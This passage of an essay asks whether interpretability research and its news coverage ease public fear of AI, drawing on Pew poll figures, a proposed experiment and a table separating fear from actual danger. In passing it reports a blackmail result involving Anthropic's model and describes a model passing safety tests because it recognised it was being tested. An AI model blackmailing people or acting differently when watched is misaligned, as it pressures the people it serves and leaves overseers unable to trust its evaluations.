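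News coverage may also exaggerate bad findings because good ones are less newsworthy. Suppose researchers examine 100 models and find a serious fault in two. Journalists will probably write about the two, and a reader who sees only those stories can't tell whether researchers examined 100 models or three. Better tools could then lead to more alarming stories even as models became safer.

### What can the polls show?

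According to Pew, 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in both 2023 and 2026. Interpretability advanced rapidly in between, so it didn't calm the public enough to outweigh everything else that happened. It might still have calmed some people while job worries or more capable models alarmed others.

It is also possible that hardly anyone noticed. The effect of a piece of research on the national figure is roughly:

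change in the figure = (share of adults who hear about it) × (share of those who change their answer)

If 5% of adults heard about the research and one in ten of them stopped being mainly concerned, the figure would fall by half a percentage point. Pew's margin of error is 1.8 points, so the poll couldn't detect a change that small in either direction.

The 2026 figure also can't reflect the July findings, because Pew finished its survey on 28 June and Anthropic published its research on 6 July. Next year's figure won't isolate the effect of those findings either, because since July people have also been able to read about Claude's actions on government websites and Amodei's call in September for AI companies to slow down.

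An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could randomly assign people to read NDTV's report, Business Standard's report or an unrelated article, then ask how anxious they felt about AI and, separately, how dangerous they thought it was.

### Less fear or less danger?

Researchers would need both questions because fear and danger can change independently:

| | AI becomes less dangerous | AI stays as dangerous |
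|---|---|---|
| People become less afraid | Developers repair a fault, and people hear about it and believe it | A company publishes a convincing explanation of an unsafe system |
| People stay as afraid or become more so | Developers repair a fault that nobody hears about | Researchers find a fault that nobody can repair, and it makes the news |

The top right-hand case is the worst for the public. People who wrongly believe a system is safe may follow its bad advice, let it make decisions without supervision, or stop asking their governments for rules. In the bottom right-hand case, people are more frightened, but they know about the danger and can try to avoid it.

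Reducing anxiety may be the wrong goal. Shen argues that people should trust a system only as much as it deserves. Shen's example is Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, which crashed fatally after an altimeter failed and the pilots continued to rely on the autopilot. The passengers would have been safer if the pilots had been more worried. By the same reasoning, people should worry about AI as much as the danger warrants, and good research should make them more worried when it finds something bad.

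This is a better aim, but it is hard to apply because nobody knows how much worry the danger warrants. AI researchers' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe vary widely. People can more easily agree on when concern should rise or fall. It should fall when a developer repairs a serious fault and independent inspectors confirm the repair, and rise when a model turns out to have passed its safety tests only because it recognised that it was being tested.

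Lying awake worrying about AI doesn't make a person safer, so it would be good if people became less distressed about AI, as long as they stayed interested in whether it was safe.

Companies have less reason to want a well-informed public if honest findings frighten their customers. Anthropic published the blackmail result itself, and the most alarming headlines were about its own model. A competitor that never looked inside its models would have had nothing to report and might have seemed safer.
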